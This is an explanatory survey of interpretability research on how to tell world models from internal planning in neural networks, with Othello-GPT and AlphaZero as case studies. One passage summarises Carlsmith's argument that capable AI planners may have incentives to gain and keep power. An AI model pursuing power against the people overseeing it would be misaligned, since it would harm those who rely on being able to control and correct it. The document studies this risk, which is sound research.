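# Distinguishing World Models from Internal Planning in Neural Networks

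## What a world model, look-ahead and planning are, and how each is detected

In a forward pass, a neural network turns an input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, which studies what these numbers represent, have found activations in game-playing networks that track the position on the board. Such an internal representation of the current state of the environment is called a world model. Planning means forming possible courses of action, predicting where each would lead, and choosing between them based on those predictions. A network can have a detailed world model without planning, and much of the evidence for world models doesn't show whether the network plans.

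The difference is easiest to see in programs small enough to read. For example, in one simple game, two players start with ten counters and take turns removing one, two or three. Whoever takes the last counter wins. A program receives the list of moves so far and must choose the next. If the program opened by taking two and its opponent took one, seven counters remain, and the only winning move is to take three. That leaves four, and whatever the opponent takes, the program can take the rest.

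Three different programs can find this move. The first has a table with an entry for every possible list of moves so far. It looks up "two, one", finds "three" and plays it. The second subtracts the moves from ten to get seven, divides by four and plays the remainder, three. The third also subtracts to get seven, but then plays out each possible move to the end of the game, finds that taking one or two lets the opponent win, and takes three.

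| Term | Meaning | In the counter game |
|---|---|---|
| World model (state representation) | An internal representation of the state of the environment that a simple function can read out | The number seven |
| Transition model | A representation of how actions change the state | Taking k counters turns n into n − k |
| Look-ahead | Internal use of information about future moves or states in choosing the present output | Settling on four as the pile to leave, and deriving the move from that |
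| Search | Generating several possible futures and comparing them | Playing out all three moves |
| Planning | Choosing an action by forming possible courses of action, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result | Playing out all three moves and taking three because that line wins |

The table program has none of these. The remainder program has a world model. It also has a transition model, because it applies the subtraction rule to every move already made, though the term fits a little awkwardly. It never applies the rule to a move it might make, so it has no look-ahead. A small rewrite would add look-ahead by having the program find the largest multiple of four below the current pile and take the number of counters needed to reach it. A future pile would then affect the choice, but the program would consider only one future and compare it with no others.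 The arithmetic barely changes, which suggests how fine the distinction can be inside a real network. The searching program would search without planning if it played out every line, then ignored the result and chose its move from the table.

All of these programs can play identical games, so a record of ordinary games cannot distinguish them. The questions here are about mechanism, and answering them requires examining the programs' internals. Ned Block's "Blockhead" (1981), a hypothetical machine that passes for intelligent by using an enormous memorised table, illustrates the same problem in philosophy. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses it as the limiting case of a system with competence but no understanding.

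Engineers who build planning systems make a similar distinction. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive, because it approximates how states change under actions, and the planner normative, because it chooses actions to serve an objective. Different planners can use the same world model, and a video generator can be a world model with no planner attached. Planners also differ in how many times they run the world model. RP1, the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), matched or beat the strongest existing planners with 9 runs per decision, while the strongest competing method needed 9,000. In this engineering literature, "world model" usually includes the transition model, but the narrower sense in the table fits the interpretability work better. The designers of such systems know where the world model is, but researchers studying a network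 that wasn't designed to have one need a criterion for deciding whether they have found it.

### A definition of a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most careful criterion. It starts with a world W and an observation function α, which turns a state of the world into an input. The network is a function f from the space of inputs X to the space of outputs Y. Splitting the network at some layer gives two functions, f1, which maps the input to the activations at that layer, and f2, which maps those activations to the output. The activations lie in a space Z, and f = f2∘f1, which means that f1 is applied first.

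A world model is then a space M together with two functions. One is φ1, which maps the full world to a simplified picture of it in M. The other is g, which maps activations to M. The network contains the world model if

φ1 = g∘f1∘α

In the counter game, W is the actual table with its counters and players, M is the number of counters left, α is the act of writing down the moves, and φ1 is the act of counting the pile. The equation holds if counting the pile gives the same number as writing down the moves, running the network up to the cut, and applying g to the activations.

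This definition would be empty without a further restriction, because one could pick any g, define φ1 as g's output, and declare a world model found. And if g is very complicated, it may be doing the computation we credit to the network. So Li and colleagues require both functions to come from classes of "simple" functions fixed beforehand. For g, that might mean linear functions, the value of a single neuron, or a very small neural network. Simplicity is harder to define for φ1, since nobody has a mathematical description of most worlds. They settle for functions a person can understand, with human labellers standing in for φ1 where necessary. They also expect the equation to hold only approximately, which allows for a network that uses a world model for part of its work and rules of thumb for the rest.

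Three more conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it straight off the input; formally, there is no simple h from X to M with h = g∘f1. The counter game fails this condition if "simple" means linear, because the size of the pile is ten minus the sum of the moves, which is a linear function of the move list. A network's representation of the pile then does not count as learned. Li and colleagues raise the same doubt about language models whose activations contain a linear map of world geography. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of that sort, so it would take more work to show that the network's version is learned.

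A world model is *emergent* if it can't be read off the output by a simple function, that is, if there is no simple h from Y to M with h∘f2 = g. If the task is to rate the sentiment of a text, a sentiment representation halfway through the network is not emergent, because the rating already gives the sentiment. The remainder program better meets this condition, because one can infer from the move "three" that the pile was three or seven, but not which.

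The third condition, *causal*, requires the network to use the world model in producing its output. Without this condition, a network could have a perfect world model in one part of its activations while its second half read only the other part. The first two conditions would still hold, but the world model would have no effect on the output. The strong version of the condition requires M to determine the output completely, meaning that there is a function φ2 from M to Y with φ2∘g = f2. The weaker and more usual version requires M to determine only some aspect A of the output, which has to vary from input to input. If h now stands for the function that extracts this aspect from Y, and φ2 runs from M to A, the requirement is h∘f2 = φ2∘g. The standard illustration is a neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its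 value tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When they held it at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. Here A is the sentiment of the text, which the neuron determines without determining the next character.

Li and colleagues explicitly exclude the effects of actions from their definition of a world model. A network only has to represent the current state, and they leave the question of whether it simulates the results of possible actions to future work. A network that works like the remainder program can therefore have a world model that is learned, emergent and causal. "Causal" here means that the representation of the current state affects the output, which doesn't imply that the network represents future states.

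### Conditions for planning

For planning, the most usable criteria come from a study of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had a difficulty with the existing definitions. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually reserves "planning" for agents that consult an explicit world model, such as MuZero, which searches a learned model of its game. Their network had undergone model-free training: nobody had given it a transition model or a planning procedure. So they dropped the explicit model and kept what it was for. A plan, for them, is a sequence of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

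1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues point out that this definition is close to older usage. Classical AI treated planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscientists define it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Under this definition, however, the agent may predict the consequences in any way.

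Bush and colleagues pair each condition with a kind of evidence. For the first, they look in the activations for concepts a plan could consist of, such as the direction in which a box will move. For the second, they look for signs that the network avoids bad plans or repairs them. For the third, they alter the plan and watch the behaviour. The second condition is the hardest to establish. Evaluating plans would make them improve as the network computes, but refining a single guess without ever scoring it might do the same. Much of the other literature does not require this condition. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, claim only look-ahead. Bush and colleagues observe that the chess study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan, so it leaves open whether the network has one.

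The planning described so far happens at decision time, when the agent is about to act, but planning can also happen earlier. In background planning, an agent uses a world model during training to improve its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, or its estimates of how good situations are. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes one common form, which trains a reactive policy inside imagined sequences of events. It also describes a form of reasoning that compares imagined futures at the moment of choice. In the counter game, the obvious way to fill in the table is to run the searching program on every position and record its answers. A program that uses the table then plays as well as the searching program but only looks up its moves. Moves that reflect foresight are therefore evidence that planning happened at some point, which may have been months earlier on another machine.

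Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI depend on this distinction. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the hypothesis that sufficiently capable and strategic planners will, by default, have incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. The argument is about systems that use models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith writes that a text predictor like GPT-3 might contain sophisticated models, but would still need to use them in generating plans. Writing an excellent business plan on request would not qualify either, unless the system did so in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. Finding a world model, however rich, therefore shows that a system meets at most one of the argument's conditions. A network with no recognisable search inside might still count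 as a planner, because Carlsmith puts no constraint on the algorithm and requires only that the system do something close enough to planning that treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour.

### Probes

Researchers usually look for a world model with a probe, a small classifier or regression model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure and most of the ways it can go wrong. The researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each input with the property of interest, such as the size of the pile. The probe learns to predict the labels from the saved activations, and the researcher tests it on new examples. In the notation above, the probe is a candidate for g.

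Whether a probe's score is high or low depends on what it is compared with, as Belinkov illustrates with a hypothetical score of 87.8. One control trains the same kind of probe on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board. If that probe does as well, the network has added nothing, so this control tests the "learned" condition. Another control swaps the trained network for one with random weights. Several studies found that a probe can decode a significant amount of information from random features, so only the margin over the random network can be credited to training.

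A further control checks the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang gave probes random labels, which a probe can reproduce only by memorising them, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tended to be selective, but more flexible probes often were not, because they could also score well on random labels. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most powerful probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That is sound for measuring information, but simple probes are better for testing whether a network *represents* the pile in the counter game, which depends on how readily the information can be extracted. The game's input already contains complete information about the pile, so a powerful enough probe could recover it from any layer that had not destroyed it.

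Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, and probes could still learn to read that property from the activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's activations and found that removing a property could make little difference even when it was easy to probe for. An earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues had a more favourable result. They shifted activations in the direction a probe indicated, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. A probe may also have found a different property from the one its label names. According to *Probing the Probes* (2025), classifier probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. *Open Problems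 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the strict view that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirm them by other means.

A probe can predict a future state that the network doesn't represent, if the present largely determines what comes next and the network represents the present well. For example, a probe trained on the remainder program can predict the pile after the program's next move, even though the program represents only the present pile, because the next pile follows from it by a little arithmetic. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) similarly argues that decoding an upcoming word from a language model's activations is insufficient evidence of planning, and that a definition of planning should require the representation to cause the word to appear.

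Researchers learn less from a probe that fails than from one that succeeds. The network may store the property in a form the probe cannot read, or it may use a different property that the researchers did not choose to probe for. A study that probes only for the state of the board has not tested for search, so its results are not evidence that search is absent.

### Interventions and activation patching

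To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers change that representation during a forward pass and check whether the output changes as predicted. The sentiment neuron was one example. A better-known one, discussed by Beckmann and Queloz, is a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge. Like probes, these experiments need a control. Bush and colleagues compared their interventions with equally large changes in random directions, since any large enough change may disrupt behaviour.

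Activation patching is a more precise kind of intervention, because the replacement values come from the same network running on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting the activations at one chosen component with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for every component produces a map of where the difference between the two sentences matters. The map doesn't show parts of the network that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that handle the grammar or the fact that the answer is a place.

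The direction of the copying matters. Suppose one input produces the behaviour under study and a corrupted version does not. Copying activations from the good run into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the good one tests whether the original activations were necessary. The two tests can give different results. If a component responds only when two earlier ones, A and B, both have the right value, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would wrongly dismiss A, though corrupting A would have revealed its role. If either A or B is enough, corrupting just one does nothing because the other still has the right value. Real networks can have similar backups. In one well-studied language task, when researchers disable an important component, another that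 is normally idle takes over part of its job, so a component may be important even if disabling it has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results support claims only about the inputs tested.

A more basic worry is that an intervention may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc even though both coordinates come from natural activations. Often this is harmless because the deviation doesn't affect the rest of the network. But the unnatural state can also activate a pathway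 that ordinary inputs never activate, so that the output changes exactly as predicted for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

To measure this danger, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off then showed which interventions had depended on them. Distributed alignment search, a method that uses optimisation to find the part of the activations whose replacement changes the answer, depended on them most. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", for three of the four pathway types, 81 to 100 percent of its successes owed more than half their effect to the planted pathways.

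The problem was less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 percent for one task, in a search that Liu and Chen had deliberately restricted to exclude the directions containing the genuine signal. Their detector is unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual, so it could have missed some cases. Still, the problem seems to occur mainly when an optimiser chooses what to change, and a plain swap of activations between two natural runs deserves more trust than a direction trained to produce the desired answer.

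Changing the stored seven to a six makes both the remainder program and the searching program take two counters instead of three. This proves that both use their world model, but it doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to alter one of the program's predicted futures, for instance by changing the evaluation of "take three" from a win to a loss. The searching program would then choose a different move, but the remainder program has no such evaluation to change.

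## Othello-GPT: a transformer that tracks the board while predicting legal moves

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over every opposing disc enclosed in this way. A player without a legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

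One move can change the colour of discs on the far side of the board, so a disc that black placed on move 5 may have changed colour several times by move 30. Working out who owns each square from a list of moves therefore requires replaying the game, which is much harder than subtracting counters from ten.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from Othello games. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It has eight layers, and each layer updates a set of 512 numbers for every move so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Given the moves so far, it assigns each square a probability of being the next move, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the move that was actually played. Its input included neither the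 rules nor the board, and did not indicate that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

Othello-GPT has two versions. The synthetic network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the championship network learned from about 140,000 tournament games in which human experts were trying to win. On games held back from training, the synthetic network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship network and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

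Memorisation can't explain the low error rate of the network trained on synthetic games. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. When tested on games that did open with C5, this network had an error rate of only 0.02 percent. Different openings can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have occurred in training, but the network's only input is the sequence of moves, and none of the test sequences were in its training data.

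### Finding the board in the activations

To look for a world model, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and slightly more powerful nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
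|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probes did much better, but only on the trained networks. Their error on the untrained network stayed at about 26 percent at every layer, so the probes were not computing the board from traces of the moves. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the move list, because discs never leave the board. So only the discs' colours count as learned in the sense Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later defined.

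Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this board. They chose a square, such as E6 holding a white disc, and changed the activations until the probe read black there. The probe stayed fixed while they repeatedly applied

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where x is the activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. A single edit was not enough. When they changed the colour of C4 at the fifth layer, the sixth layer changed it back, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original game. The best results came from repeating the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last.

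Suppose black is to move, D6 is black, E6 is white and F6 is empty. Black may play F6 because that would enclose E6. If E6 were black, there would be nothing to enclose on that line, and F6 would be illegal unless another line allowed it. If E7 is white and E8 is empty, changing E6 to black would also make E8 legal, because E7 would then lie between E6 and E8. If a network uses its board representation, changing E6 to black in that representation should make it drop F6 from its predictions and add E8, even though the list of moves it received has not changed.

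Othello-GPT's predictions did change in this way. Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the legal moves missing from this set and the illegal moves in it. Across 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. In another 1,000 cases, using positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because no training game could have contained those positions.

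### "Mine" and "yours"

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that these probes and edits were more powerful than necessary. Nanda's blog post, *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world* (2023), gives a simpler account, which came from examining individual neurons. Some neurons were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 responded on black's turns when D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one, and on white's turns when the colours were reversed. In both cases, the opponent had the disc on D1 and the player about to move had the disc on E2.

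The network encoded whether a disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. This explains why the linear probes had failed to recover the disc's colour. A direction in the activations that corresponds to black on one move corresponds to white on the next, so a linear probe trained on all moves together receives contradictory examples. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the disc's ownership with whose turn it is.

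Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" and trained new linear probes, which reached 99.6 percent accuracy. Linear probes for black and white had never exceeded about 75 percent. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, used the same labels and reached 99.5 percent. This encoding makes sense in hindsight, because the network predicts moves for both players in turn and the same rules apply to each.

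The linear code also allowed a much simpler intervention. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here p is the direction and α its strength. The average error was 0.10, slightly lower than the older method's 0.12 on the same test. Adding the "empty" direction could also erase a disc, with an average error of 0.02. This method gives better evidence than the older one that the network uses its board, because no optimiser adjusts the activations. It still needs some tuning, and Nanda's first attempts worked only at certain layers and strengths.

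A network can also represent the board without using it to predict moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT, and even the smallest, with one layer, predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones, but editing that representation did not change the predictions to match. Such edits did change the predictions in a four-layer network and in all but the last two layers of the full eight-layer network. The probes were near their most accurate in those last two layers, but by then the network had probably already used the board to select its moves.

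A 2025 replication trained seven language models on Othello games and found that, like Othello-GPT, they had formed a representation of the board. This result strengthens the case for a world model, but the replication tested for the board layout, not for search.

### How the network computes the board

A transformer cannot follow a game as a person would, by keeping a board and updating it after every move. The board for move 20 is complete only in the later layers, and the early layers processing move 21 have no access to it. Updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as there are moves, but Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 59 moves.

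In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed that the network combines many local rules, a "bag of heuristics". Their best-known example is a neuron in layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7). If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This rule is often right, because a player who has just played A4 may well have captured along that line. But it doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so the neuron also fires when it shouldn't. Other rules then have to outweigh it, and the board representation takes more layers to become correct.

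Lin and colleagues also found rules for the second step, getting from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by one opposing disc and then one of the player's own. For about three quarters of these patterns, they found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detected the pattern almost without error, either alone or together with others that allow the same move. They thought a bag of heuristics was the more likely explanation, but could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

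In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The tree accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then chose a pattern that makes a move to a particular square legal and silenced the neurons matching it. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 percent of the first group and 0.76 percent of the second.

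That tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. In more than nine cases out of ten, however, the prediction was not eliminated, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, reports "mild evidence" against the heuristics account. Maar had found neurons that seemed to detect when a particular line of discs should flip. If those neurons compute the flips, silencing all the others should leave that computation intact. But keeping only the selected neurons worked no better than silencing every neuron, except in later layers, where the selection was so large that few neurons were silenced. Maar notes that the experiment covers one narrow family of rules and that the code may contain a bug.

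These results conflict less than they appear to. Singh and colleagues had their clearest successes with neurons that read the finished board and pick out legal moves, while Maar tested neurons that help build the board. The evidence for simple one-neuron rules is therefore good for picking out legal moves and weaker for building the board. Maar found that much of the board is computed by attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input. Many attention heads copy each disc's ownership from earlier moves, giving extra weight to the moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this process matched the attention layers' output for about 82 percent of occupied squares.

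A board representation built from unreliable local rules still counts as a world model, because the definition doesn't depend on how the network builds it. The distinction between "heuristics" and "an algorithm" may also be less sharp than it sounds. An ordinary program for finding legal moves checks every square in every direction, and if it ran all those checks at once, it would look like many unrelated local rules.

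The network doesn't always depend on the complete board either. From about move 30 onward, Nanda and colleagues found that the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.99 without the edit, which suggests that the network uses both the board and simpler rules. Its predictions are also least reliable at this stage. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the synthetic network gives more probability to illegal moves as the game goes on, reaching an average of 7.1 percent at move 58. The 0.01 percent error rate is much lower because it counts only the network's top prediction.

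### Why predicting random legal moves requires no search

All of this concerns the present board. There is also a strong reason to think that the synthetic network has no use for future ones. Let b be the current position, including whose turn it is, and let L(b) be the set of legal moves. In the random games, the probability of the next move m is

P(m) = 1/|L(b)| if m is in L(b), and 0 otherwise

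The network's training score is best when its output matches these probabilities. If there are eight legal moves, the ideal output gives each a probability of 1/8, whether the move wins or loses the game. The score depends only on the next move, so even perfect search for the best move could not improve it, and giving that move extra probability would make it worse.

The argument depends on each move in the random games having been chosen uniformly from the legal ones, because then only the current position matters for predicting the next move. Nanda and colleagues, who used the same network, state that the moves were chosen this way, and Singh and colleagues likewise describe the network as learning a uniform distribution over legal moves. Li and colleagues, however, describe the games as a uniform sample of the leaves of the game tree, that is, of all possible complete games. Taken literally,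 this would undermine the argument. A move that could be followed by three different complete games would be three times as common in the data as a move that could be followed by only one, so predicting moves well would require estimating how many complete games could follow each.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on Othello games and trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards. In another test, the researchers gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a small sample. The networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label when the boards had the same legal moves. This held for all five architectures the researchers tried.

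These experiments measure what a network learns easily from a little new data, so they don't contradict the probes that read the board with 99 percent accuracy. But they suggest that training on legal moves makes the networks most sensitive to the features of the position that affect which moves are legal.

One objection is that a move is legal only if it would turn over at least one disc, so perhaps a network that predicts legal moves must already be predicting one step ahead. A program could work like that by placing a disc on each empty square in turn, computing the resulting board, and checking whether any other disc had changed. It would then be applying a transition model to moves that nobody had made yet.

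The network could also identify legal moves without constructing any future board. A move turns over a disc exactly when the current board has, in a line, the empty square being played, one or more opposing discs, and then one of the player's own. Lin and Singh each describe neurons that respond to patterns of this kind, so the known parts of the network seem to work by recognising patterns on the current board.

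Researchers have found representations of moves' effects in Othello-GPT, but only for moves already played. Nanda and colleagues could read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed that information for one disc, the predicted moves shifted toward those that would be legal if the disc had not been flipped, with an average error of 0.49, compared with 1.69 without the edit. In this respect, Othello-GPT resembles the program in the counter game that subtracts each past move from ten.

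Cao and colleagues studied the game's dynamics as well as its states. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, enclosing nothing, and making a move that would have been legal for the other player. An illegal move also tends to change the activations by an unusual amount, but this signal was only moderately reliable. Ranking a randomly chosen legal move and illegal move by this signal gives the correct order about 68 percent of the time. The signal comes from the network's response to a move that has already entered the game. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

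If some undiscovered part of the network does compute which discs each possible move would flip, the network would contain information about possible next boards, which is a weak form of look-ahead. This still wouldn't be planning, because the network would check each move separately against a rule and give every legal move the same probability, without comparing where the moves lead.

The argument from the task shows only that search is unnecessary. The network could still search, and none of these studies tested for it. They didn't probe for the boards that candidate moves would produce, or alter a predicted future to see whether the output changed. Networks can also contain things that their output doesn't depend on, like the unused board in the one-layer network, and more than half of the neurons in layer 5 still lack a good description in terms of short rules. Even so, search is unlikely,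 because it would take up much of an eight-layer network and training gave the network no advantage for doing it.

### The network trained on expert games

The argument doesn't apply to the championship network. Experts choose moves for their consequences, so anything that helps identify a good move also helps predict the next move. A network with enough capacity could in principle improve its predictions by working out those consequences.

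Li and colleagues found a difference between the two networks when they altered the represented contents of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of each network's top move changed. In the synthetic network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, those squares usually mattered too, but so did many others. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the championship network had learned to make strategically good moves, which depend on the whole board.

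Either search or simple pattern recognition would make the network sensitive to the whole board. Experts value corners, for instance, and a network can learn that a corner move is likely without calculating what the corner will be worth twenty moves later. The edits changed only the present board, so, as in the counter game, they don't show whether the network is searching or recognizing patterns.

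The championship network's world model is also less coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues gave both networks pairs of different openings that lead to the same position. The same continuations are legal after either opening, so a network that tracks the board should accept the same ones. The synthetic network did well, while the championship network failed for most pairs. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves and let it continue. The synthetic network's games remained almost entirely legal, but the championship network began making illegal moves almost immediately.

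The experiments don't show whether purposeful play leads to a poorer world model. A commenter on Nanda's blog post argues that a player trained only to win can discard any part of the position that doesn't affect its choice. In the commenter's extreme example, an Othello player with a "win" button available on the first move would learn to press it and nothing else about the game. But the championship network was trained to imitate experts, not to win. It also had less than a hundredth as many games to learn from as the network trained on random games, and expert games cover a narrower range of positions. Either of these differences could also explain its poorer world model.

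Good predictions of expert moves would not be evidence of planning either. In the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan. On new pairs of points, 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible, but it frequently failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, and its navigation broke down when the experimenters forced it to take detours. A program had found the training routes by comparing alternatives, and the network could reproduce the program's results for most trips without a coherent map on which to compare alternatives itself.

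To test whether the championship network looks ahead, researchers would have to probe it for a move later than the one it is about to predict, such as the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe would have to predict that later move better than a probe given the true current board, and changing the network's representation of the move would have to change its present prediction. The experiment would make little sense on the synthetic network, where later moves are random and there is no particular continuation to represent. It is better suited to networks that play well, which is one reason the search for look-ahead moved to chess.

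## AlphaZero: chess concepts inside the network, search outside it

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It did not lose a game in a 100-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program, which runs the network many times before each move to compare possible lines of play. The system as a whole therefore plans by design, but what the network does in a single forward pass is a separate question.

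### How the network and the search work together

The network is a function

(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position, p gives a probability for each move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The output that produces p is called the policy head, and the one that produces v is the value head. Unlike Othello-GPT, this network doesn't have to work out the board from a list of moves, because its input states where every piece stands.

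The search program uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of moves. At each point it favours moves that have a high probability under p, that have led to good values so far, and that it has rarely tried.
2. When the line reaches a position the program hasn't examined yet, it runs the network on that position.
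3. It adds the resulting v to the running average for each move along the line.

One round of these steps is called a simulation, and AlphaZero runs 800 of them per move in self-play. The share of simulations that began with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. In training games AlphaZero mostly picks moves at random in proportion to π, and in matches it plays the move with the most simulations.

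To follow a line of play, the program must compute the position that results from each move. Silver and colleagues supplied the rules of chess, so the transition model is ordinary code outside the network. The complete system meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning: it forms lines of play, evaluates them by where they lead, and chooses its move accordingly. The network directs the search. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

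Each finished game then provides training data. For every position in it, the program has stored π and the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term makes v a better prediction of the result. The second, summed over the moves a, brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search. The third discourages large weights. The improved network then guides the search in new games, which supply better training data. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design learned Go, chess and shogi, but that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The search method is general, and most of the skill at a particular game is in the network.

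### Chess concepts in the network's activations

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network trained without human games represents the concepts human players use. They defined a concept as any function from the network's input to a number, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which adds up separate scores for features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They also wrote 116 of their own, including forks, pins and whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

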